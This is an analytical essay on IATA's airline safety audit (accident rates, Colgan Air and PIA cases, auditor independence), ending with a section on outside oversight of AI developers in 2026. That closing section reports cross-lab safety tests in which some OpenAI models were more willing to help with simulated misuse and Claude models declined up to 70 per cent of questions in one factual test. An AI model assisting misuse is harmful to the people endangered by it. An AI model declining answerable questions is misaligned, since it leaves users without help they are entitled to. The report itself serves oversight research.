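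In Africa, it is hard to separate the audit's effect from other differences between airlines. Unregistered airlines had about four times the accident rate of registered ones. With 33 accidents in all, the uncertainty range for that ratio is about 1.7 to 8, so the difference is surely real. But Africa has more than fifty aviation authorities of very uneven quality, and the two groups of airlines also differ in the aircraft they fly. Of the six African accidents on IATA's original list for 2023, one involved a registered airline, Allied Air, with a Boeing 737. Four of the other five involved small propeller aircraft: two Embraer 120s, an Antonov 26 and a Let 410. An operator flying cargo into rough airstrips with two elderly Antonovs would have a high accident rate even if it passed an audit.

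In 2025 IATA put the accident rate of its African members at 1.60 per million flights and that of African non-members at 22.62. The members had one accident and the non-members had six. The non-members made only about 265,000 flights, so each accident added nearly 4 to their rate.

Wealth is the hardest cause of lower accident rates to isolate in IATA's tables, and it seems to matter most for small carriers. An airline that can pay for the audit, and for the repairs and training that follow, can probably also pay for spare parts and simulator time. Tables sorted by region or registry status cannot show which of these prevented accidents.

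### Jets and propellers

IATA attributes part of the gap to aircraft type. It says unregistered carriers operate "mainly" turboprops (propeller aircraft with turbine engines), while registered carriers fly mostly jets. Over the past five years, turboprops had 3.70 accidents per million sectors, compared with 0.98 for jets. Turboprops tend to fly short routes to small airports, and the older ones lack equipment that newer jets carry.

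IATA's own flight counts don't support the word "mainly". In the data behind the 2024 update, unregistered airlines flew 9.6 million jet sectors and 1.6 million turboprop sectors that year, so 85 per cent of their flights were by jet. From 2020 to 2024, turboprops made up a fifth of their flights, compared with 7 per cent of registered airlines' flights.

Splitting the accidents of those five years by type of aircraft gives a more interesting result than the fleet mix does.

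| 2020–2024 | Registered | Unregistered | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jets: accidents | 96 | 41 | |
| Jets: rate | 0.87 | 1.27 | 1.5 |
| Turboprops: accidents | 10 | 48 | |
| Turboprops: rate | 1.19 | 6.02 | 5.0 |

The mix of aircraft explains very little of the difference in accident rates between registered and unregistered airlines. Registered airlines' turboprops were almost as safe as their jets, so their overall rate would hardly have changed if they had flown as large a share of turboprops as unregistered airlines did. Most of the difference comes from unregistered airlines' turboprops, which had 48 accidents on 8 million flights. Among jets, the accident rate of unregistered airlines was 1.5 times that of registered airlines, with a rough uncertainty range that starts just above 1.

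Registered turboprop operators may have benefited most from the audit, because they are often regional carriers whose managers would otherwise see few outside inspectors. But a registered turboprop is likely to be a modern ATR or Dash 8 flying under a larger airline's brand, while some unregistered ones are Soviet designs from the 1960s and 1970s. IATA's data compare registered and unregistered airlines by region or by engine type, but not by both together. Nobody can therefore use them to check whether a registered ATR in Latin America is safer than an unregistered one there, which would be a much better comparison.

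### Which airline a crash belongs to

IATA assigns an accident to the airline that operated the flight, not the one that sold the ticket. On 18 May 2018 a Boeing 737 crashed just after take-off from Havana and 112 people died. It was a Cubana flight, but Global Air, a small Mexican charter company, supplied the aircraft and crew.

IATA must have counted the Havana crash against unregistered airlines. By its totals, registered airlines had 256 deaths on board in 2018, 67 of them on IATA members and 189 on registered non-members. Lion Air of Indonesia, a registered non-member, had 189 deaths that October, which accounts for all the deaths on registered non-members.

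IATA reasonably counted the Havana crash against Global Air rather than Cubana, because an auditor would have needed to examine Global Air's pilots and mechanics. But a passenger who chose Cubana because it was registered would have got no protection from its registration. One such decision can change a year's results. IATA also publishes a "fatality risk", which adds up the share of people on board who died in each accident and divides the total by the number of flights, so a crash that kills everyone counts as 1 whatever the size of the aircraft. In 2018 the risk was about four times as high on unregistered airlines as on registered ones. It would have been twice as high if IATA had counted the Havana crash against a registered airline.

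Subsidiaries raise a similar difficulty. A subsidiary, China Eastern Yunnan, was operating the China Eastern flight that crashed in March 2022, killing all 132 people on board. China Eastern belongs to IATA, but the data behind the 2024 update put the deaths under registered non-members, which makes the members' record look better.

The accident record of registered airlines includes the Lion Air crash and an Ethiopian Airlines crash that killed 157 people five months later. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, and investigators traced both crashes largely to flight-control software that Boeing had designed. An audit of the airlines could hardly have found the problem, so the record includes deaths that the audit had little chance of preventing.

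### Fatal crashes

Most of the accidents counted in these rates injure nobody. The most common kind in 2025 was the tail strike, in which the rear of the aircraft scrapes the runway, followed by landing gear failures. Passengers presumably care more about fatal crashes.

Registered airlines have a larger advantage in fatality risk. From 2011 to 2024 their risk was 0.07 per million sectors, while that of unregistered airlines was 0.39, more than five times as high. Registered non-members again fell between members and unregistered airlines, at 0.17 compared with 0.05 for members. Unregistered airlines had a little over twice the fatality risk of registered non-members, compared with 1.3 times the rate for accidents of all kinds. This is probably the best evidence in IATA's data that the audit has an effect. But the ratio is based on few crashes, the equivalent of about twelve with no survivors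 among registered non-members, so the true ratio could be not much above 1 or as high as 4.

Accident figures for a single year are close to meaningless. In 2024 nobody died on board an unregistered airline's aircraft, and 244 people died on registered ones, most of them in the crash of a Jeju Air Boeing 737 in South Korea. IATA suggested that the unregistered and non-member airlines' clean record with jets might be due to "smaller fleets, regional or shorter operations". That caution is sensible, and it applies equally to years when registered airlines have the better record.

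From 2020 to 2024, the fatality risk for jets was 0.03 per million sectors at both registered and unregistered airlines. As with accidents in general, the difference was among turboprops, where the risk was 0.17 at registered airlines and 1.1 at the others.

### What happened when members had to join

Comparing groups of airlines can never fully rule out selection bias. Following the same airlines over time is a better method, and IATA created an unusual opportunity to do this when it made the audit a condition of membership, because the requirement brought in airlines that had not volunteered.

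The data behind the 2024 update go back to 2005 and allow a crude version of this test. In 2005 registered airlines flew 7.8 million sectors and had 1.41 accidents per million. By 2007 they flew 17.0 million and their rate had doubled to 2.83, while the rate for the whole industry barely changed. The registry had evidently taken in airlines with worse records than those that joined first. Reluctant members did not account for most of the increase in accidents, however. Registered airlines had 48 accidents in 2007, while all IATA members, registered or not, had 26, so at least 22 involved non-members that had joined the registry without any threat of expulsion.

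This weakens the simplest version of the selection argument, in which only safe airlines sign up, but it also weakens the case for the audit. In 2009 and 2010, when every IATA member was registered and the first rush of registrations was over, registered non-members still had 3.9 accidents per million sectors, not far below the 4.6 for unregistered airlines.

Members' accident rate did not visibly improve when the audit became mandatory for them. It was 1.44 accidents per million sectors in 2005 and 2006, when many had yet to be audited, and 1.45 in 2009 and 2010, when all had passed. Non-members' rate went from 4.74 to 4.38 over the same years. Between 2009–2010 and 2020–2024, the rate fell by 45 per cent for members and 51 per cent for non-members. If the audit had been driving the long decline in accidents, members' rate should have fallen faster than non-members'.

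Two things weaken this evidence. Some non-members also took the audit, so non-members are not a clean comparison group. More importantly, the members' figures combine airlines forced to join the registry with those already on it. In 2005 members flew 13.4 million sectors, at least 5.5 million of them by airlines not yet registered. Those airlines had at least 11 of the members' 22 accidents. If the audit had cut their accidents by 30 per cent, the members' overall rate would have fallen by only about 15 per cent. With about 40 accidents in each two-year period, a change of that size would be indistinguishable from random variation.

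A proper test would separate the two kinds of member. It would take the airlines that registered only after the board announced the rule in December 2005 and measure how much their accident rate changed between, say, 2003–2005 and 2009–2011. It would then subtract the change over the same years among members that had registered earlier. Anything that affected both groups, such as better aircraft or the recession of 2008, would cancel out, and what remained would be an estimate of the effect of being made to take the audit:

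effect = (late joiners after − late joiners before) − (early joiners after − early joiners before)

Researchers would have to keep the 21 airlines that left IATA without passing the audit among the late joiners, because dropping the weakest members would make the group look safer. They would also have to decide when the treatment began, since airlines fixed many problems before the auditors arrived. Early joiners would be a poor control group if they were still improving as a result of their own first audits.

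Even a careful version of this test would have limited power. At about 2 accidents per million sectors, the late joiners would have had some 33 accidents in three years. A 30 per cent cut would bring this to 23, with an uncertainty range from a fall of about 60 per cent to a rise of about 20 per cent. The test could probably detect a halving of accidents, but it would miss an improvement of a quarter or a third, which is the most that the figures for registered non-members suggest.

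IATA's yearly updates do not include such a test. They compare averages for groups of airlines that change each year, and do not follow individual airlines. An outsider could attempt the test with the published accident lists, commercial schedule data and old copies of the registry. The test could also include airlines that are not IATA members, which joined the registry at different times and so allow many small before-and-after comparisons.

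IATA could use the data it already holds to run a much better test of whether the audit lowers accident rates. It knows when each airline first passed, what the auditors found and when the airline fixed it. If fixing faults prevents accidents, airlines that had to correct 200 findings should have improved more afterwards than airlines that had to correct five. Less serious events, such as unstable landing approaches, happen often enough to give an answer within a few years, and many airlines already record them in their flight data. IATA could do this within its confidentiality rules, which allow anonymous statistics.

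## Does the audit stand in for weak state oversight?

Critics have complained that states with weak regulators rely on the audit instead of building up their own oversight, and that capable regulators ignore its findings. If they are right, the first group should rely on the audit less and the second should use it more. The evidence for both complaints is thin, and most of it comes from Africa and from two airlines, Colgan Air and Pakistan International Airlines.

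### What IATA asked of African governments

IATA has urged African governments to use the audit since at least 2006, usually while asking them to improve their own regulators. In 2006, according to Breaking Travel News, Bisignani wanted governments to build IOSA into their oversight and to stop licensing "flag of convenience" airlines, which are based in one country and registered in another. In 2017 a successor, Alexandre de Juniac, asked governments to use IOSA and complained that only 22 African states had put at least 60 per cent of ICAO's oversight standards into practice, IATA reported. In 2018 the number was 24, which de Juniac called "not good enough". In April 2026 IATA again asked governments to use the audit and improve their regulators. It put the average effective implementation score in 46 sub-Saharan states at 60.34 per cent, about nine points below the world average.

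After a safety summit in Johannesburg in 2012, IATA and ICAO called in a single plan for independent and properly funded aviation authorities, working oversight in every African state and, by IATA's account, an IOSA audit for every African carrier. African governments adopted similar targets in Abuja later that year. About 25 African countries were then on the European Union's list of banned airlines, according to an official quoted by Aviation Week.

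IATA has not offered the audit as a replacement for a regulator, but requiring airlines to take it costs a government far less than an independent authority does. If governments were using the audit to avoid building regulators, we would expect them to have required the audit and neglected the authority.

They seem to have done neither in the first three years. Engineering News' *African aviation safety improving but more needs to be done* reported in 2015, the year the targets fell due, that no African country had yet required its airlines to take the audit. Progress on independent authorities was also slow. Twenty airlines had gone through an IATA-sponsored training programme, but only seven had joined the registry by the end of 2014.

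The claim that no African country required the audit conflicts with Egypt's 2006 order. It also seems to conflict with Bisignani's remark that year that Madagascar had "moved forward" on IOSA and that Nigeria was following. ICAO groups Egypt with the Middle East, which may explain why the 2015 count left it out. Madagascar and Nigeria may have announced a policy without writing a rule.

Governments had their own reasons not to require IOSA registration. In April 2008, eight months before IATA's final deadline, 15 of its African members still had unresolved audit findings, according to IATA. A government that required registration then might have had to close its national carrier. Private bodies have been more willing to require it. The African airlines' association requires its members to pass either IOSA or IATA's assessment for smaller operators, and it urges states to meet the Abuja targets,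 according to AFRAA (2023).

### Have states that adopted the audit neglected their regulators?

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of state oversight scores before and after a government began to require or rely on the audit. Outcomes in individual countries vary. In 2019 IATA named Mozambique, Rwanda, Togo and Zimbabwe as countries that had built IOSA into their oversight. Five years later Zimbabwe was one of six states with an open significant safety concern from ICAO. Nigeria, which IATA had expected to adopt the audit in 2006, now has an oversight score above 90 per cent. Neither case is strong evidence about the audit's effect, because Zimbabwe's government was short of money for most of the period and it is unclear what Nigeria did about IOSA.

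ICAO already holds most of the data for a better test. It scores states by subject as well as overall, and the audit bears on some subjects much more than others. IOSA auditors examine how airlines fly and maintain aircraft, and they do not examine aerodromes. If a government let the audit do its work for it, its score for overseeing airline operations should have fallen behind its score for overseeing aerodromes, compared with the same gap in similar states without a mandate:

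displacement = (change in operations score − change in aerodrome score, in states with a mandate) − (the same difference in states without one)

Suppose a state that required IOSA raised its aerodrome score by 15 points and its operations score by only 3, while its neighbours raised both by 12. Subtracting the aerodrome gain from the operations gain, and then subtracting the same difference for the neighbours, gives (3 − 15) − (12 − 12) = −12. Results that far below zero in several states would be good evidence that the audit had displaced government work. A result near zero would count against that claim, and a positive one would suggest that audit reports had helped inspectors.

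Testing whether requiring IOSA displaces state oversight would take a list of when each government began requiring it, and IATA has not published one. The test would also be limited by the weaknesses of ICAO's scores, some of which are more than ten years old. A government under foreign pressure over its airlines might require IOSA and hire airline inspectors in the same year, which would hide any displacement. Counts of inspectors and of their inspections at each airline would be more informative than scores, because an authority can answer many of ICAO's questions with documents.

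The complaint that weak states use the audit as an excuse for poor oversight is plausible but so far unproven. The African record suggests that regulators are weak for other reasons. Governments were underfunding them long before the audit began in 2003, and most were unenthusiastic about adopting it.

### Colgan Air: findings that the inspector never read

Colgan Air, an American regional airline on the IOSA registry, flew for larger carriers under their names. On 12 February 2009 one of its aircraft, flying from Newark as Continental Connection flight 3407, crashed into a house near Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people on board and one person on the ground.

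The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed the crash mainly on the captain. The crew were approaching in icing weather and had turned on a switch that made the stall warning go off at a higher speed, to leave a margin for ice on the wings. But they had set a landing speed of 118 knots, which was right for an aircraft without ice, and with the switch on it should have been 138. The warning went off at 131 knots, when the aircraft was not close to stalling. The captain should have lowered the nose but instead pulled back on the controls, which caused the stall, and kept pulling as the aircraft's safety system tried to push the nose down. NTSB (2010) also blamed the crash partly on Colgan's poor procedures for choosing speeds in ice.

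Before joining Colgan, the captain had failed three government flight tests at the first attempt and disclosed only one of them. The captain then failed two more checks at Colgan. The airline's managers could not easily see the pattern because staff entered brief results into a computer system and destroyed the detailed paper forms. Colgan's date for one failed check was also twelve days earlier than the FAA's.

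IATA and the Department of Defense both audited Colgan in 2007 and recorded findings. At least one concerned the airline's internal evaluation programme, the system by which an airline audits itself. Hersman later said the auditors had found it "ineffective". According to the NTSB's *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010), Colgan had no sound programme at the time of the audits, and one would probably have prevented the problems with the training records. American rules did not require such a programme, so in this case the audit went further than the regulator and found a real weakness.

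IATA accepted Colgan's corrections in September 2007, and the Department of Defense accepted them the following April. In October 2007, a month after IATA closed its findings, the captain failed the second of the two Colgan checks, the one with conflicting dates. When the aircraft crashed sixteen months later, the records were still too sparse to show a trend. Either the new evaluation programme had not yet reached the training department, or it met IATA's standard but did not work very well. An auditor who closes a finding from a few documents can easily miss either problem.

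The FAA's principal inspector for Colgan's operations knew about the audits but had no copies of the reports. He believed that IATA's findings were minor, and that the Defense Department's concern was outside an FAA inspector's job because it involved something the FAA did not require. The NTSB did not say whether the findings were minor, but it thought that the audits "might have alerted him to items that required close review".

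The inspector was also short of time and help. In the year to February 2008, Colgan had bought 15 aircraft of a type it had not flown before, hired about 200 pilots and opened a base at Newark, growing by about 30 per cent. The NTSB found no sign that the FAA had enlarged the team that supervised the airline. The inspector learned to fly the new aircraft in the same two months as Colgan's first pilots.

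It is far from certain that the audit report would have saved the flight. The inspector would have had to read the finding, connect it with the pilot records, notice one captain among several hundred pilots and persuade Colgan to provide more training. In 2006 the FAA had issued a notice recommending extra training for pilots who repeatedly failed checks, but the inspector told the NTSB's hearing that he had not heard of it. He might well have left an IOSA report unread too.

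Still, the case supports the complaint that a capable regulator ignored the audit. The FAA did not rely on IOSA at Colgan, since its inspector thought the results unimportant. If Colgan had been a foreign partner of Continental, FAA rules would have required Continental to show the agency that an auditor had checked Colgan. Because Colgan was an American airline, the FAA relied on its own inspectors, who did not see the audit.

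### What changed after the crash

Rosenkrans reported that the FAA's inspectors still had no guidance on IOSA in late 2010, and it is unclear whether the agency has given them any since.

Most of the reforms concerned pilots. Congress passed a law in 2010 that ordered a database of pilots' records and led the FAA to require 1,500 hours of flying experience for most new airline co-pilots. Colgan expanded its training in how crews work together, using parts of Continental's course. The NTSB recommended that the FAA monitor fast-growing airlines more strictly and use more inspectors, but did not mention outside audits in that recommendation.

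The FAA had also promised in 2009 to seek the power to review agreements between large airlines and their regional partners. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Growth of Domestic Airline Code Sharing Warrants Increased Attention* (2013), it dropped the idea because it believed the large airlines were already cooperating more closely with their partners. The FAA regarded the agreements as purely financial. But 12 of the 13 that the inspector general's staff obtained included payments to the regional airline for punctuality, and some included penalties for cancelling too many flights. Such terms give an airline a reason to fly when it perhaps should not. Five large airlines had set up safety programmes with their partners, though some shared much more information than others.

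Five years later the same office examined how the FAA spots rapid growth at regional airlines, the condition that had strained its inspectors at Colgan. According to CFO (2018), the office found the process "ineffective in key areas" and the inspectors' tools confusing and subjective. The FAA, with thousands of staff, had trouble using its own warning signs, so its neglect of IATA's is less surprising.

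### Pakistan: a registered airline with suspect licences

Pakistan International Airlines (PIA), the national carrier, joined the registry in 2005. In August 2019 it passed its eighth audit in a row, according to Holiday Weekly's *PIA Successfully Completes* (2019). On 22 May 2020 one of its Airbus A320s crashed in Karachi, killing 97 people. A month later the aviation minister told parliament that 262 of the country's 860 pilots held suspect licences.

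PIA acted first. It grounded about a third of its pilots (150, according to Dawn's *Credibility crisis hits PIA, CAA over 'dubious licences' of pilots* (2020)) and asked the regulator for the names of the others under suspicion. On 25 June, IATA blamed "the licensing and safety oversight by the aviation regulator" and said it was seeking more information, in a statement quoted by The Express Tribune's *Pakistan pilot licence irregularities are 'serious lapse'* (2020). Five days later, EASA suspended PIA's authorisation to fly to Europe. Within days, the British regulator followed, as it was legally required to, and the United States withdrew PIA's permission for charter flights.

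PIA stayed on the registry. IATA carried out two extra audits over the following year, one limited and one covering the whole airline, and then renewed the registration until June 2023, according to Business Recorder. Airport Technology reported that an audit in 2020 took four people one week. That is 20 to 28 auditor-days, depending on whether they worked through the weekend, fewer than the 30 that IATA now treats as a minimum.

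IATA's auditors would have had difficulty finding the problem with PIA pilots' licences. Newspapers called the licences fake, but the main accusation was that pilots had cheated in the regulator's exams. If so, the regulator had issued the licences itself. An auditor who checked a pilot's file would have found a valid document, and the regulator would have confirmed that it was genuine. Geoffrey Thomas, the editor of AirlineRatings, nevertheless said that the IOSA audit and ICAO's audit of the country "should pick this up". AirlineRatings' *Pakistan International Airlines downgraded to a one-star airline* records that the website took away the three stars it had given PIA for being IOSA-registered.

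An audit can examine how an airline tests its pilots. Airlines check their pilots in a simulator at regular intervals, and a pilot who does not know how to fly an approach should fail there, even with a licence. If PIA's checks were rigorous, the cheating mattered less than it seemed, and if they were lax, IATA's auditors had a fair chance to notice. Nobody has published enough of the audit reports to tell which was the case.

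EASA's concerns about PIA's safety management system are harder for IATA to explain. They were part of the reason EASA suspended the airline, according to Flight International. Yet PIA had passed IOSA, which covers the same system, ten months before the suspension. The system may have deteriorated, EASA may have applied a stricter test, or IATA's auditors may have confirmed that the system existed without finding out whether it worked. IATA's newer maturity assessment addresses that last weakness, which suggests that IATA had come to recognise it.

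| Date | Decision | PIA's position |
|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | IATA's auditors pass PIA | Registered, flying to Europe |
| June 2020 | EASA suspends its authorisation | Registered, barred from Europe |
| April 2021 | PIA passes IOSA again | Registered, barred from Europe |
| After December 2021 | ICAO withdraws its concern about Pakistani licensing | Barred from Europe |
| November 2024 | EASA lifts the suspension | Free to return to Europe |
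| July 2025 | Britain ends its ban | Free to apply for British flights |

PIA hoped that passing the audit in 2021 would help to reopen its routes, but it was still waiting for ICAO to audit the Pakistani regulator (Hanif, 2021, *PIA passes IATA's safety audit*). After ICAO did so and withdrew its warning, EASA called this an important step but kept the suspension. In 2024 the European Commission said that PIA "still fails to demonstrate effective compliance" with safety standards, Dawn reported. EASA lifted the suspension that November because it had regained enough confidence in the Pakistani authority's oversight, according to its statement in Aviacionaldia. Pakistan's defence minister later blamed the whole ban on an "irresponsible statement" by the minister who had spoken in parliament.

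EASA therefore followed its stated policy of not accepting an industry audit as a substitute for its own assessment. For more than four years, being on the registry was not enough to get PIA into Europe, and its access eventually depended on the state regulator. The Pakistani case is poor evidence that capable regulators depend on IOSA. It does show that an airline can pass the audit repeatedly while the authority that licenses its pilots is failing, and that IATA will keep such an airline on its registry.

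### The large crashes of 2025

Three airline crashes each killed more than 40 people in 2025, and the operators had different standing with IATA. Air India, whose Boeing 787 crashed after take-off from Ahmedabad in June with 260 deaths, is an IATA member and so had to be on the audit's registry. PSA Airlines, whose jet collided with an army helicopter near Washington in January with 67 deaths, was not a member, but it flew under American Airlines' brand, so it was probably on the registry. Angara Airlines, a small Siberian carrier whose 1970s-built Antonov crashed in July with 48 deaths, was not a member and does not seem to have been on the registry.

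Registration does little to explain the first two crashes. Indian investigators reported in July 2025 that the fuel supply to both of the Air India jet's engines had been switched off seconds after take-off, but had not yet established why. The main issue in the Washington collision was how helicopters and airliners shared the airspace beside an airport, which is the government's responsibility. Angara's crash fits the worry about weak oversight better, but the airline was apparently not registered. It was flying old aircraft under the supervision of Russia, which was among the states with an open ICAO safety concern at the end of 2024.

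### Who pays the auditor

Both complaints assume that the audit is a reasonably good check on an airline. An obvious reason to doubt this is that the airline pays for it. When Colgan was audited in 2007, it could also choose the audit firm, but IATA now makes that choice.

The best evidence on whether such arrangements matter comes from pollution control in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state. Gujarat required certain factories to hire a private auditor each year to measure their air and water pollution and report to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

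The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to a new system and left the rest as they were. Under the new system, factories no longer chose their auditors, who were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of factories soon after the audit. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

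Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine particles of soot and dust), but the engineers' measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as we would expect if they wanted to please their clients. Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report a factory as compliant when it was not. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

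Factories in the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, a modest average fall that came mostly from the worst polluters. The more honest audits led to cleaner factories, presumably because the owners expected the regulator to act on a bad report. If the regulator had filed the reports unread, as the FAA's inspector in effect did with Colgan's, the factories would have had less reason to clean up.

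IATA's system now resembles the Gujarat reform in some respects.

| | Gujarat reform | IOSA with outside firms | IOSA now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | Random assignment | The airline, from IATA's list | IATA; the airline may reject one person |
| Who paid | A central fund, at a fixed fee | The airline paid the firm | The airline pays IATA, which pays the auditor |
| Repeat checks | Engineers re-measured a random sample | IATA observers at some audits | IATA's quality staff; outside reviews of its system |
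| Pay for accuracy | In the second year | None known | None known |

Under the new system, an auditor's income no longer depends directly on one airline's goodwill, which was probably the worst feature of the old system. The Gujarat experiment suggests that auditors should therefore report more problems. The rise in non-conformities in IATA's 2025 audits fits this, but IATA changed the audit method at the same time, so the cause of the rise is unclear. The Gujarat experiment changed assignment, payment and checking together, so it is also unclear which change had the largest effect there.

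The conflict of interest has moved from the auditors to IATA, which depends on airlines for its fees and is governed by its members. An auditor no longer has to please the airline, but IATA would lose a member if it removed a large airline from the registry.

IATA's checks differ from Gujarat's in an important way. An observer who sits in on an audit sees an auditor who knows about the observer. The engineers in Gujarat arrived afterwards, and the auditor could not know which factories they would visit. IATA could copy this by sending a second team, without telling the first, to a random sample of airlines within days of an audit. Comparing the two lists would even give a rough estimate of what both teams had missed:

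total problems ≈ (first team's findings × second team's findings) ÷ findings made by both

If the first team found 20 problems, the second found 18, and 12 appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be 20 × 18 ÷ 12 = 30. The first team would have found two-thirds of them. The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every problem is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams would tend to spot the easier problems, so the true total would probably be higher than 30.

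There are reasons to expect less bias in aviation audits than in Gujarat's. The factories there did not bear most of the harm from their smoke, while an airline that crashes may lose its aircraft, its passengers' trust and perhaps its whole business. Its managers therefore have some interest in hearing about their faults. Partner airlines may also read an IOSA report, and they would blame IATA if it were unreliable. But crashes are rare, and a manager who has to renew a registration by next month may care more about meeting the deadline than about finding faults.

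### Would weak states be worse off without it?

IATA usually replies that the audit was never meant to replace a regulator, and it blamed the state for the licensing failure in the Pakistani scandal. This is partly fair, because IATA cannot examine pilots or withdraw a licence. But IATA has also used its registry's accident record to persuade governments. In 2018, for example, de Juniac said that registered carriers in Africa were "performing three times better" than the rest. If the audit deserves credit for a registered airline's good record, it also deserves some of the blame when a registered airline's safety system turns out to be poor.

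Some oversight is better than none. In a country whose authority has few inspectors, IATA's team may be the only competent outsiders to examine an airline's training and maintenance in a two-year period. Removing the audit would not create a competent regulator. IATA said in 2017 that the 33 registered carriers in sub-Saharan Africa had half the accident rate of unregistered ones. Much of that difference probably exists because safer airlines are more likely to register. But the audit may account for some of it, and there is no comparable figure to support the argument that the audit does harm.

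The reply has limits because the audit does not reach the airlines that most need oversight. *Catalytic Aspirations* (Rosenkrans, 2010) summarises a book by Charles Schlumberger, a World Bank air transport specialist who studied African aviation for seven years. Schlumberger rated aviation safety as good in six African states, marginal in 16 and poor in 31, and named a lack of continued surveillance by governments as one of the two most critical problems. The large African carriers that flew to other continents had an excellent safety record. Many accidents instead involved operators of old Western or Soviet-built aircraft, which had at least 29 accidents between 1998 and 2007. Authorities often did not investigate these crashes fully, so the causes are mostly unknown.

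Operators like these rarely sell seats through foreign partners or need IATA membership, so they have no commercial reason to get an audit. A government could require one, but it would still need inspectors to enforce the rule and officials willing to ground operators that failed. Even then, the rule would not cover some of the riskiest flights. Schlumberger found that in many African countries the air force carried passengers and cargo for profit, supervised by the defence ministry and not the aviation authority.

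## What outside checking of AI developers exists in 2026

The airlines that took IATA's first audits already held government certificates, and many had let partners inspect them. By contrast, no American or European authority licenses frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and each company has largely decided for itself what outsiders may examine. In the second half of 2026, governments and the developers began to change this.

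### The developers' association

The nearest thing AI developers have to IATA is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In mid-2025 these six were its only members, so it did not include xAI or any Chinese developer.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, an applicant must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale. It must publicly acknowledge that these models carry risks, publish its guidelines for handling those risks, and give evidence that its safety reviews can delay or stop a release. It must also support outside evaluations and help pay for the Forum's work for at least three years.

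These are sensible conditions, but the Forum's criteria include no audit to check that a company meets them, no renewal date and no procedure for expelling a member that later weakens its safety reviews. By contrast, an IATA member has to pass its safety audit again every two years.

IATA and the Frontier Model Forum are governed in much the same way. The Forum's *Our mission* describes a board of members' representatives and a budget funded by members' fees. The Forum works on best practices, research and the exchange of information. In February 2026 it published an update on how its members share information about threats and vulnerabilities. This sharing is closer to IATA's pool of incident reports than to its audit.

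### A planned standards authority

Three of the Forum's members now want a second body with a broader role. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea from Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis (Digital Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Hassabis had proposed a self-regulator like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The companies had not announced a launch by early December.

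FINRA is private, but American law requires most brokers to join it, and the federal Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. SAFA would have neither legally required membership nor federal supervision. The three companies initially wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order stalled, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Li Jia (2026), in a Chinese-language article for Wallstreetcn, attributes the delay to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

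Li writes that the new body would support outside testing before a model's release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, and spell out how developers should keep promises they have already made. It would also certify auditors, much as IATA did when outside firms carried out its audits.

Much is still undecided, including whether SAFA should test models itself and what powers it would have over a company that ignored it. The working group also has to define a "frontier" model, which will determine which developers are covered. The first round would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, whose files anyone can download. Some people in the industry worry that SAFA could become a barrier to competitors who had no part in writing its standards. IATA faced a similar problem with small airlines, but it already had about 260 members when it made its audit compulsory, while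 SAFA would begin with three.

### A promise to hire auditors

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (which later reports list under SpaceX) signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. Amazon and Microsoft, both members of the Forum, did not sign. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the text, under which each company is to control and monitor its models, give an internal team the power to check those controls, bring in an "independent external auditor or evaluator", and put an independent committee of its board in charge of the results.

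The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no enforcement mechanism (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Basu (2026) summed up one of its terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published a timetable. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets it out:

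| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee |

The companies are therefore due to hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards that the auditors would presumably check, and they have no deadline for completing an audit. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, as many IATA members did at the end of 2006, but those airlines had a year to complete the audit and knew what it would cover.

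Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may do the assessments, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that helped design its controls, or leave the hardest risks out of the audit, and still keep its promise. Avani Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules on who may do them, but the accord does leave these points undefined. Even the American code-share programme required the FAA to accept each airline's audit method first.

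### Rivals testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. This is the closest AI developers have come to the audits that airlines carry out on their partners. Each company gave the other access to models already on sale and relaxed some of the surrounding safeguards so that the testers could see how the models themselves behaved.

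The companies published their results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's own models. It also found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more but also got more wrong.

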